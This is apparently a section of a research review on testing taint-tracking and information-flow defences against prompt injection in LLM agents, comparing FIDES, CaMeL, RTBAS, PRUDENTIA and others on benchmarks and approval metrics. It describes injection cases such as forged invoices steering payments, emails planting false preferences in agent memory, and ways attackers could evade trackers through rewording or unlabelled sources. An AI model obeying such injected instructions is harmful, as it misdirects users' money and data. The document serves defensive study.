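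Sometimes the policy itself determines the correct answers. With policies enforced, AgentDojo scored three attacks on FIDES as successful, but Costa and colleagues reduced the number to zero after inspecting them by hand. Across their tests, some of the discrepancies were scoring errors, where AgentDojo counted a call that the policy engine had blocked. In others, the attack had an effect that the policy permitted, such as sending a Slack message with no link in it. Allowing that message is a false negative under AgentDojo's answer key but a correct decision under the policy. Zhou and colleagues likewise claim that their defence has zero false negatives "relative to the enforced policy".

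### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed list of attacks can prove that a defence fails, but it cannot show how the defence would fare against someone who studies it and keeps trying. Count a case as missed if at least one attack in the set gets through. Adding attacks to the set can turn a blocked case into a missed one but never the reverse, so, leaving sampling error aside,

FNR for the fixed list ≤ FNR for every attack an adversary could find.

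Debenedetti and colleagues score groups of attacks in this way. When they took the most effective of four wordings for each case, attack success against GPT-4o rose by another 10%. They consider a static list of attacks unsatisfactory because it is easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo to let others add attacks suited to the defence under test. Later researchers have often run the supplied attacks anyway. Costa and colleagues and Summers and colleagues each used one.

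The lower bound can be far below the true rate. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded 100% of the time against a combination of two defences and bypassed 12 others about as easily. All of these defences were probabilistic, meaning they make an injection less likely to work but don't rule it out. The result is a reason for caution about fixed tests in general, but it does not measure how well taint trackers resist such attacks.

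A fixed list of attacks may not test a defence at all with recent models. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, all four models resisted all 105 Slack attacks with no policies enforced, so the standard attacks could not test the policies. To simulate a worst case, the researchers altered their system so that any subagent that read an injection would carry it out. They then ran the 105 cases seven times with each model. Without policies, between 16% and 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, AgentDojo recorded 29 successes in 2,940 runs, all from an injection task whose check counts opening a particular web address as harm. Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 by hand and found no security violation.

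This simulation tests enforcement better because it does not depend on the attack misleading the model. But it covers only five attacker goals in one environment, and the researchers chose its labels and policies. An attacker adapting to a taint tracker would gain more from finding an unlabelled source or a harmful action that the policy permits than from writing more persuasive text.

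## False positives from labels that spread too far

Label creep is the spread of a restrictive label to data and decisions that did not depend on the labelled source. It happens because the join rule can add restrictions but never remove them. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise three emails and post the summary to Slack. Costa and colleagues use almost the same task to compare agent designs. In the simplest design, which adds every tool result to the conversation, the task fails in four steps.

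1. The context contains only the user's request, so its label is T (trusted).
2. The agent reads the emails. Anyone could have written them, so they carry the label U (untrusted), and the context's label becomes T ⊔ U = U.
3. The model writes a summary and proposes a call to `send_message`. The text and the decision to send it both inherit U.
4. The trusted-action rule requires a trusted decision, so the policy engine blocks the call.

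If the emails are harmless, this is a false positive. The emails stay in the conversation after the task ends, so if the user next asks for a calendar entry, the policy engine blocks that call too.

The U label is correct for the summary, which draws on the emails, but wrong for the decision to post, which the user made before the agent opened the mailbox. FIDES and another design, CaMeL, deal with this by keeping decisions separate from untrusted content. Two other methods, permissive propagation and RTBAS, work out which parts of the context an output used and drop the labels of the rest. They could remove the U label from the calendar entry but not from the summary, because the summary uses the emails.

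In a single model call, most labels that the join passes on are accurate. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined calls to language models in 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that only 12–14% of the inputs inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output. Label creep builds up over many calls and depends on how a system's agents are connected. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated tasks of 20 tool calls shared among five agents, without running an LLM. With four sensitive calls per task, the share of calls carrying the sensitive label was about 5 percentage points higher when messages went through a central orchestrator than when agents were linked directly. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread, but no arrangement prevented it. The simulation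 counts every call that carries the label, but a real policy would block only some of them.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted results

Putting every tool result in a variable would protect the context, but it would also hide harmless information the model could have used. FIDES compares the label of each field in a result with the context's current label, and hides the field only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. For the Slack task it makes three calls:

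1. `read_emails(number=3)`, whose result goes into a variable.
2. `query_llm`, which passes that variable to the quarantined model with a request for a summary. The summary goes into a second variable.
3. `send_message`, with the second variable as the message.

The main model never reads the emails, so the context and the decision to send both stay trusted. The message itself is labelled U, which the policy allows.

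Instructions in an email can still make the quarantined model write an empty or misleading summary, which the assistant will post. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could also require trusted arguments. But that policy would block every accurate summary of outside text.

Allowing untrusted arguments is riskier when the argument is a bank account number. In the AgentDojo tests, the rule for payments checked the label of the decision to pay and ignored the labels of the arguments. The rule would allow a payment even if the assistant took the account number from a forged invoice, left it in a variable and passed it to the payment tool. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) tests this weakness on a reimplementation of FIDES, which missed five of eight attacks and blocked three of nine harmless actions. The paper proposes giving each argument its own rule, which FIDES's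 labels are detailed enough to support.

Some tasks require the agent to learn something from the hidden text before it can choose the next step. For example, a user might ask for a calendar event only if one of the emails requests a meeting. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer yes or no and show the main model only that answer. A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. FIDES records the type of the answer alongside its security label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no and still reject an untrusted sentence. The version tested on AgentDojo left out constrained decoding, which forces an answer into the required type, so its results do not measure this mechanism.

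### FIDES's results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES and the simple agent with and without policy checks, using two OpenAI models from 2024. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four environments with equal weight.

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no policy | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Simple agent with policy | 41.9% | 44.4% |
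| FIDES, no policy | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES with policy | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Switching on the policy lowered the simple agent's score by about 40 percentage points with either model. It lowered FIDES's score by 11 points with GPT-4o and 17 with o1, so hiding untrusted results prevented more than half of the drop.

With FIDES, the model also fails some tasks before the policy blocks anything, because it has to work with variables. Task completion fell by 24 points with GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or failed to consult the quarantined model when it should have, but by only 6 points with o1. These failures are not false positives, and better models should make fewer of them. The policy itself caused a larger drop with o1 than with GPT-4o, probably because o1 could complete more of the tasks that the policy then blocked.

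The results for each environment show where a better model could still help. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of calls depends on data the agent has to read. The last column gives the share of tasks where it does not, all of which FIDES should in principle be able to complete. The other two columns give o1's results with the policy on.

| Environment | Simple agent | FIDES | Tasks with steps independent of the data |
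|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 48.0% | 64.5% | 95.0% |
| Travel | 75.0% | 68.0% | 90.0% |
| Banking | 37.5% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 17.1% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

FIDES has almost reached this limit in Banking and Slack. The limit is approximate because agents sometimes complete a data-dependent task by guessing. Still, a better model would probably gain little there without a change to the policy or the planner. Many of the failed banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended, but for a user with a genuine bill, the blocked payment is a false positive.

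Workspace and Travel leave more room for better models to improve results. The simple agent beats FIDES in Travel because the policy lets many travel tools run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks. Hiding results there gains little and makes the task harder for the model.

With policies on and GPT-4o as the model, FIDES's only advantage over the simple agent is that it completes more tasks, since neither let through an attack that Costa and colleagues counted as real. With policies off, 152 attacks succeeded against the simple agent and 21 against FIDES, so hiding results is not enough to stop all attacks. FIDES does not try to stop attacks that only change what the assistant tells the user, such as an injected recommendation to visit a particular place, and Costa and colleagues did not count these.

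AgentDojo's labels also suit FIDES because Costa and colleagues assigned them according to where the attacks were. Cai and colleagues counted 106 false positives for FIDES on TaintBench's 200 harmless scenarios.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), the main model writes a complete program from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data. For the Slack task, the program would fetch three emails, have a quarantined model summarise them, and post the result. An email cannot add a step because the program already exists. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks labels through the program's variables, much as a taint tracker does in conventional software.

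*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) points out that CaMeL can track labels through one program written in advance, but not through a series of programs that each respond to the previous result. The agent therefore cannot revise its plan after seeing a result. Many ordinary requests require such revision, for example finding out why a booking failed and trying something else.

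A fixed program can also contain a way around the restriction. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes reruns of CaMeL on a task that asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The model wrote a loop that could carry out an instruction for any of the available tools, so the file's contents could determine what the program did. An injection succeeded in two trials of this task when policy checks were off. Turning the checks on blocked every attack in the reruns, but CaMeL then completed far fewer tasks.

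Zhou and colleagues measured this loss on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with newer models. They compared CaMeL with their system, ELBA, in which the agent writes Haskell programs and can start subagents after it has seen some data. When a subagent reads untrusted text, its label rises but the label of the agent that started it does not. The subagent keeps its tools, and each tool checks the subagent's label before running. The table shows how many of the 21 tasks each system completed in a single attempt without attacks.

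| Model | CaMeL, policy off | CaMeL, policy on | ELBA, policy off | ELBA, policy on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Across the four models, CaMeL completed 61 of 84 attempts with the policy off and 20 with it on. ELBA completed 64 with the policy off and 37 with it on. The two systems completed almost the same number without policies, so planning in advance did little harm on these tasks until CaMeL also had to enforce label rules. ELBA's loss may be smaller partly because it enforced different policies. ELBA also took about three times as long to run, because its agents call the model again as they receive new data.

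Slack is a difficult environment for these defences, as the FIDES results also show, but CaMeL fails harmless tasks in other environments too. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in AgentDojo but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 and let a few attacks through. Some of CaMeL's failures may come from the adapter that connected it to the benchmark. In the small test in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, a reimplemented CaMeL caught all eight attacks but also blocked six of the nine harmless actions.

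CaMeL also reduces task completion when several agents divide the work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts AgentDojo to teams of agents and reports a substantial drop when CaMeL is applied to each agent, and usually a slightly larger drop when it also covers the messages between them.

### Permissive propagation: keeping the labels that mattered

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposed keeping only the labels of inputs that influenced the answer. In one example, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A web search returns a trusted page that gives 8.4 million and an untrusted page that gives around 8 million. The usual join of their labels makes the answer untrusted, although the trusted page alone would have been enough to answer the question.

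Their method first generates an answer y from the full context C. It then takes a less restrictive label and forms a smaller context C′ from the documents that label allows. The less restrictive label is acceptable if

U(y | C) − U(y | C′) ≤ λ,

where U is the negative of the answer's perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds the answer, and λ is the tolerance. Suppose the New York answer has a perplexity of 1.10 with both pages and 1.25 with the trusted page alone. The difference is 0.15, so a tolerance of 0.2 would accept the trusted label. Had the answer depended on the untrusted page, its perplexity without that page would have been much higher.

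The system then discards the first answer and generates a new one from C′. The new answer can depend only on documents that its label covers, even if the influence test was wrong or an attacker manipulated it. An error in the test can therefore make the answer worse, but it does not let untrusted text into an answer labelled trusted.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on 40 handwritten agent conversations with two sizes of the Llama-2 model. A less restrictive label was possible in 20 of the conversations. The 7-billion-parameter model found it in 17 and the 70-billion-parameter model in 19. The smaller model also dropped a label that the answer needed in one conversation, and the larger model did so in two.

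The method did less well on questions about pairs of news articles, one trusted and one not. The smaller model found the better label for 57% of the questions that allowed one, and the larger model for 39%. Of the labels the smaller model relaxed, 23% left out an article that the answer needed, compared with 19% for the larger model. In an agent, each of these mistakes could lead to an incomplete answer or a failed task.

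Performance also depends heavily on λ. If λ is too low, the system keeps labels it could have dropped, and if λ is too high, it discards documents it needs. The best value was much higher for the news articles than for simple lists of personal details, so a developer would have to tune λ for each kind of data. The method also needs extra model calls, and their number grows with the number of labels, but the search stays short when the only labels are trusted and untrusted.

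An attacker can exploit the method to cause false positives. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that distracting text in an untrusted document can prevent the system from finding a less restrictive label. The attacker can then stop the agent from acting but gains no control over it.

### RTBAS: hiding what the next step does not need

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents that make a series of tool calls. Before each step, a screener picks out the parts of the conversation that the step needs. RTBAS joins the labels of those parts, hides everything whose label is more restrictive than the joined label, and lets the model propose its next call from what remains. If the joined label breaks the policy for that call, RTBAS asks the user.

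RTBAS has two screeners. One is a second LLM that classifies passages as relevant or irrelevant. The other is a small neural network that does the same using attention scores, which indicate how strongly a model drew on each part of its input. Like permissive propagation, RTBAS hides the passages whose labels it drops, so a screening mistake can cause a task to fail but cannot let a hidden passage influence the tool call.

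Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, skipping every call that would have needed the user's approval. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the LLM judge and 7.4% with the attention screener. RTBAS did best in Travel and Workspace, where it slightly outperformed the undefended agent. In Slack it completed only 22% of tasks with the judge and 33% with the attention screener. Many Slack tasks involve acting on the contents of a website, so the website is relevant, its untrusted label correctly stays, and better screening would not help. FIDES completed 48% of the Slack tasks with the same model, though under different labels and policies.

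In a separate test of the labels themselves, Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks about shopping, payments and flight bookings, and annotated each tool call with the kinds of private data it used, such as a card number or an address. They measured how often the defence's label matched the annotation exactly, and counted unnecessary confirmation requests (false positives) and cases where the defence failed to recognise that a call needed private data (false negatives). The last two columns show their rates converted back into numbers of tasks.

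| Method | Exact label | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTBAS, LLM judge | 70.0% | 3 of 37 | 4 of 37 |
| RTBAS, attention | 57.3% | 6 of 37 | 4 of 37 |
| Always ask the user | 56.7% | 11 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
| Hide all private data | 22.3% | 0 of 37 | 19 of 37 |

The attention screener's exact-match score is hardly better than the score from assuming that every call uses all the private data in the conversation, but the screener caused about half as many unnecessary requests. Exact match is a poor guide to false positives because it counts a label with one category too many as wrong, even if RTBAS's request was necessary.

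The false negatives here are mostly tasks the agent could not complete, rather than leaks. Hiding all private data produced 19 of them because an agent cannot, for example, book a flight without a card number. The published false positive rates, such as 8.1% for the LLM judge, use all 37 tasks as the denominator. The rates would be higher if the denominator included only the harmless cases.

RTBAS roughly doubled the running time and cost on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The average time per task rose from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 with the attention screener and 9.7 with the judge.

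### Dropping labels without a second answer

Sightline, the tool by Xu and colleagues, keeps the model's original output instead of generating a second one, and removes the labels of inputs that the output appears not to have used. This is faster, taking 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. But unlike with a second generation, wrongly removing a label causes a real missed flow, because the untrusted text has already shaped the output.

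The usual ways of detecting influence make such mistakes for different reasons. Gradient methods measure how much a small change in the input changes the probability of the output. Their signal contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the output the model produced. If an email raises the probability of the answer "approve" to 99.9%, the factor is 0.001 and the email appears to have almost no influence. In one in five outputs from the model Qwen3-8B, p was above 0.99.

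Checking whether the output changes when an input is removed does not work if another input contains the same information. In Siddiqui and colleagues' method, dropping the untrusted label is justified when a trusted copy exists, because the system writes a new answer from that copy alone. Sightline, however, keeps the original answer, which may have come from the untrusted copy.

Attention errs in the other direction by flagging too much text, since a model can attend to text, such as a separator between two passages, without using it. Sightline therefore trains a classifier on labelled examples to tell which attention patterns indicate use. It sets the classifier's threshold to miss, on average, no more than a chosen share of true flows. With that share set at 1%, Sightline removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model.

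In a test with an agent running on Qwen3-8B, Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep and missed a true flow in 3.9% of episodes. No attack call got past the integrity policy. But the 1% limit depends on new calls resembling the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker has a strong incentive to write text that doesn't resemble them.

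## Human approvals as a measure of false positives

The tests of FIDES and CaMeL above treat a blocked call as final, but many deployed agents ask a person instead. Microsoft's Agent Framework can be set either to block a call that violates the policy or to ask the user to review it. If the agent asks, a false positive interrupts the user, but the task can still succeed. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four relied on asking the user at least some of the time.

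### Approval load and TCR@k

Kolluri and colleagues propose two metrics for agents that ask. For a run τ, let v(τ) be the number of tool calls that violate the policy and so need a person's approval. Over n harmless tasks with one run each,

approval load = sum of v(τ) over the runs that complete their task,

TCR@k = number of tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k, divided by n.

TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes with no approvals, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with unlimited approvals. Because the tasks are harmless, every approval in a completed run is a false positive. The approval load is therefore a count of false positives, not a rate.

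Suppose an agent attempts five harmless tasks:

| Task | Completed | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| List today's appointments | Yes | 0 |
| Post a summary of three emails to Slack | Yes | 0 |
| Pay the October invoice | Yes | 1 |
| Carry out ten jobs listed in an email | Yes | 10 |
| Rebook a cancelled flight | No | 6 |

The approval load is 11, since the six requests in the failed run don't count. TCR@0 is 2/5 = 40% and TCR@1 is 60%. TCR@k stays at 60% until k reaches 10, when it rises to 80%.

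The email with 10 jobs causes 10 of the 11 approvals. If the user endorses the email once instead, the load falls to 2 and TCR@1 rises to 80%. TCR@0 stays at 40% because the endorsement counts as an intervention.

### Comparing agents with the same number of approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated how much these defences reduce task completion, because they compared a defended agent's TCR@0 with an undefended agent's TCR@∞. Agents such as GitHub Copilot already ask before consequential actions, so in practice an undefended agent needs many approvals to reach its full completion rate. The table shows how much the choice of comparison affects their results on AgentDojo with GPT-5. The simple agent has no label checks and asks for approval before every consequential call. PRUDENTIA is their own agent.

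| Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

In the older comparison, FIDES completes 57.1% of tasks and the simple agent 72.3%, which suggests that the defence lowers task completion by 15 percentage points. When both have the same limit on approvals, FIDES completes more tasks than the simple agent, by 22 points with no approvals and by 7 with unlimited approvals. PRUDENTIA completes as many tasks with no approvals as the simple agent does with unlimited approvals.

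The right comparison depends on what the operator would do without the defence. An operator who would otherwise approve every consequential call gains a lot from label checks. One who would let the agent run unsupervised already gets 72.3% with no interruptions, but risks an attack. For operators like this, the older comparison measures what they lose by adding the defence. Many users are in the second group. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions with the company's coding agent start with permission checks switched off. Anthropic has since replaced prompts with an automated check as the default on most of its plans.

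### PRUDENTIA: planning to need fewer approvals

PRUDENTIA is built on FIDES and uses the same label checks. In FIDES, the model that plans the task doesn't know the policy, so it may open an untrusted email and only then discover that it can no longer send a message without approval. PRUDENTIA makes three changes:

1. Each tool's description states the policy for that tool, and the model keeps track of its context's label.
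2. Before opening a variable that hides untrusted data, the model has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.
3. The model then chooses between asking the user to endorse the data and opening it without asking.

In one run, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link from a recent email. The model's plan contained no consequential calls, so the model opened the untrusted text without asking the user and finished the task with no approvals. A request for endorsement would have been an unnecessary interruption.

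The model's choices affect how often the user is interrupted, but the label check determines which calls need approval. A poor plan can waste the user's time without letting a violating call through.

The table compares the agents on AgentDojo with four OpenAI models. Each figure is the mean of five repetitions.

| Model | TCR@0, FIDES | TCR@0, PRUDENTIA | Load, simple agent | Load, FIDES | Load, PRUDENTIA |
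|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% | 59.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% | 48.2 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% | 48.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 52.0 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

The paper's headline figures are that PRUDENTIA's TCR@0 is up to 9 points higher than FIDES's, with o3-mini, and its load up to 1.9 times lower, with o4-mini. The full results vary more widely. PRUDENTIA's TCR@0 is almost 16 points higher and its load 5.7 times lower with GPT-5, but FIDES is better on both measures with GPT-4o. On o3-mini, the difference in load is smaller than the variation between repetitions. Kolluri and colleagues explain that reasoning models cope better with the extra complexity of variables and labels, which suggests that current models would benefit at least as much as GPT-5.

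Labels reduce the load even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Adding label checks to the simple agent on o3-mini cut its load from 48.2 to 32.4 without changing its completion rate.

Michael and Roesner write that PRUDENTIA "incurs high user overhead" because it relies on asking the user, but they based this on its design and did not count its prompts. On AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, PRUDENTIA needed about one approval for every 11 tasks it completed with GPT-5, and one for every two or three with GPT-4o. The GPT-4o rate fits their description better.

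PRUDENTIA also uses more compute than FIDES. On o4-mini, a banking task took an average of 7.9 turns, compared with 3.4 for FIDES, and used about six times as many input tokens. With GPT-4o, the cost of a banking task rose from 1.5 to 3.9 US cents, which is still little compared with the cost of a minute of someone's time.

On WASP, the benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals with any of the four models tested and stopped every attack. The simple agent needed between 1.0 and 3.7 approvals per task, and injections diverted it in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. Kolluri and colleagues expect FIDES to perform similarly to PRUDENTIA on WASP. But WASP has only two harmless tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and the agent can do both without reading anything that users wrote. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many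 approvals PRUDENTIA would need in tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Both metrics are based on the assumption that the person approves every call needed for a harmless run to succeed. For attacks, Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person rejects every harmful call. Studies of real reviewers contradict both assumptions.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the task and seven went beyond it. People who had to decide on every action allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. If each decision is independent and one refusal makes the task fail, a task that needs ten approvals succeeds 0.941¹⁰ = 54% of the time. In the five-task example, this lowers the expected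 completion rate from 80% to 70%. With one endorsement instead of ten approvals, the rate falls only to 78%.

The same people allowed 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task. Not all of these approvals were clear mistakes, since 88% of the group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Still, an error rate of this size would undo much of a defence's benefit. In the earlier invented test, the defence blocked the attacker's action in 51 of 100 attack runs and missed it in 9. If it had instead asked a person who approved 40.3% of such actions, about 21 more attacks would have succeeded, raising the attack success rate from 9% to 30%.

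In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. With a short conventional approval prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the harmless ones. A prompt that also showed the user's original instructions and how earlier steps led to the request reduced approvals to 24.2% of the unsafe requests and 85.8% of the harmless ones, and raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds.

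Reviewers may do much worse when danger is rare. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic published the result to support replacing prompts with its own automated check.

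The decline over a session suggests that fewer approval prompts could also make each review more careful. Yan's study found no sign of this over a short session. People who saw only ten prompts, because a model had allowed the other eight actions, approved 46.1% of the actions that went beyond the task, slightly more than people who saw all 18 did. The result may differ over longer use, and Aljumaily and colleagues had to assume a rate of fatigue when they simulated such use.

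Some users stop reviewing approval requests altogether. Of the 290 incident reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved users who had switched to automatic approval. Too many false positives had led these users to give up this protection against real attacks.

### Failed runs and unequal approvals

Approval load leaves out failed runs. Kolluri and colleagues justify this by noting that in most failed runs the agent kept repeating calls that violated the policy, and that a person would soon have stopped it. But the person would have seen some of those requests first, so the load understates the interruptions. Leaving out failed runs also favours agents that fail at difficult tasks. FIDES has a low load with GPT-4o partly because it completed only 56.3% of tasks with unlimited approvals, compared with 72.2% for the simple agent.

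A fairer report gives the number of approvals per completed task together with the completion rate. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a command-line shell that tracks the labels of the files and websites each command reads. On office tasks, the shell needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower.

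Counting every approval equally also hides differences in effort and risk. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of its plans, so they seem to think more about a whole plan than about one command. They might give similar attention to endorsing a document, but no one has measured this for PRUDENTIA. Endorsing a document should also take longer than approving a call, because the user has to read it. At 16 seconds each, ten approvals take nearly three minutes, so a one-minute endorsement that replaced them would still save time.

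Fewer approvals can also mean more risk. If the email with ten jobs also contains a hidden instruction to pay an attacker, call-by-call approval shows the user that payment as a separate request. After an endorsement, the trusted-action rule allows the payment without asking the user. One careless endorsement can therefore do more damage than one careless approval, and an approval load of 1 instead of 10 doesn't capture this difference.

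A permission with limits is a possible compromise. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the user allow a type of action within a boundary, such as searching files in one folder, and asks again only when a call crosses that boundary. On 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, the system allowed 98.3% of harmless calls without asking and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded the user's permission. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of the 291 calls that exceeded permission.

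## False negatives from flows the tracker does not follow

A reviewer can judge only the calls that a tracker refers for approval. If untrusted text reaches a sink without its label, the policy engine allows the call without telling the user. Trackers can miss a flow when a model rewords the text, when the text affects only a decision, or when the agent saves the text and uses it in a later session.

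### Rewording, steering and memory

*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of rewording that defeats string matching, in which a model turns "fix the login bug" into "Resolve the authentication issue". The two phrases share only the word "the". The paper's scale of what models do with an input runs from copying it, through rewording and summarising it, to reducing it to a single value, such as a rating of 4 for a long product review. Of 8,119 input-output pairs based on real applications, 33% had whole phrases copied into the output, and in 7% the input had no visible effect.

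In an implicit flow, data influences a decision without contributing any content. Suppose a forged email says that a supplier never received its October payment. The assistant pays again, taking the amount from the company's ledger and the account number from the supplier register. Nothing in the payment call comes from the email, but the assistant would not have made the second payment without it. FIDES would still block the call if the main model had read the email.

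Memory separates the source from the sink in time. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory may store the claim as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context. Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems on 155 series of tasks, and all five were vulnerable.

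Memory systems often reword what they store. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four routes by which outside text enters an agent's memory. In three of them the model decides what to write, for example when it condenses a long conversation. Their attacks planted content 50.5% of the time on average. They also observe that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from.

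Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, tested whether the untrusted label survives from one session to the next. In the first session, an agent summarises an outside vendor's document and saves the summary under the user's name. In the second, it retrieves only the summary and proposes sending an email. A digital signature check accepts the summary because its signature is genuine, and finds no link to the vendor's document. Their system records which entries each new entry came from, so it still treats the summary as untrusted and blocks the email. With GPT-5.3 Codex, the agent sent the email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with their system.

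Their system still needs an estimate of how much each entry influenced the next, and it drops the label if the estimate falls below a threshold. In one simulated schedule, the influence is 0.9 for the first rewriting and falls by 30% with each later one. By the fifth it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 keeps the label through four rewritings and drops it at the fifth.

Ouyang and Hou write that FIDES does not keep labels when an agent saves a summary to memory, though they did not run FIDES. But in the formal model of Costa and colleagues, whatever a tool writes to the agent's data store gets a label. The gap would therefore arise in a deployment that saves the data but not its labels at the end of a session.

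### The limit of explicit secrecy

As noted earlier, Costa and colleagues' guarantee for secret data does not cover what the choice of tool calls reveals. They call the property they prove explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect on stored data of the tool calls made in a run, and let d₁ and d₂ be any two starting states with the same public data but possibly different secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that

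g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂),

where =ₗ means that the public data are the same. In other words, the calls the agent made must not copy anything secret into public data. But the definition applies the same g to both states, so it ignores the possibility that a different secret would have led the agent to make different calls.

For example, a user might ask an assistant to publish a job advert only if the confidential sales forecast is above target. The advert is a public document, and the assistant passes it to the publishing tool by variable name. The check on the tool's arguments finds only public data, and publishing the advert has the same effect whatever the forecast is. Explicit secrecy therefore holds, but anyone who knows about the condition can tell from the advert's publication that the forecast was above target.

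An agent that makes ten such yes-or-no choices can reveal up to ten bits. A stronger property, non-interference, would rule out these leaks. Costa and colleagues reject it, pointing out that TaintDroid and web browsers made the same compromise. Their model also leaves out leaks through timing and the size of network messages. A test that uses explicit secrecy as its standard counts all of these leaks as correct decisions, so its false negative rate excludes them.

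### How NeuroTaint audits a run

Cai and colleagues built their tracker, NeuroTaint, to find reworded content, steered decisions and flows through memory. It examines the log after a run has finished, so it can report a forbidden payment but cannot stop it.

NeuroTaint first builds a provenance graph, whose nodes are tool calls and whose edges carry labels between them. When the agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels with it, and it restores them when the agent retrieves the text. If the graph connects a source to a sink call, NeuroTaint compares the source's text with the call's arguments in up to four stages:

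1. **Marker.** NeuroTaint adds a unique random code to the source's text when the agent reads it, and looks for the same code in the sink call.
2. **Shared text.** It finds the longest sequence that the two texts have in common and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A result of 0.15 or more normally counts as a match.
3. **Similar meaning.** A small language model turns both texts into vectors. A cosine similarity of 0.60 or more counts as a match, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
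4. **Fragments.** NeuroTaint splits the source into groups of sentences and compares each group separately, because one planted sentence has little effect on the vector for a long web page.

If all four stages fail, NeuroTaint tests whether the source influenced the decision. It replaces the source's text with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks an LLM whether the agent would still make the same call. If the LLM answers no, NeuroTaint reports a flow. In the example of the second October payment, the correct answer is no.

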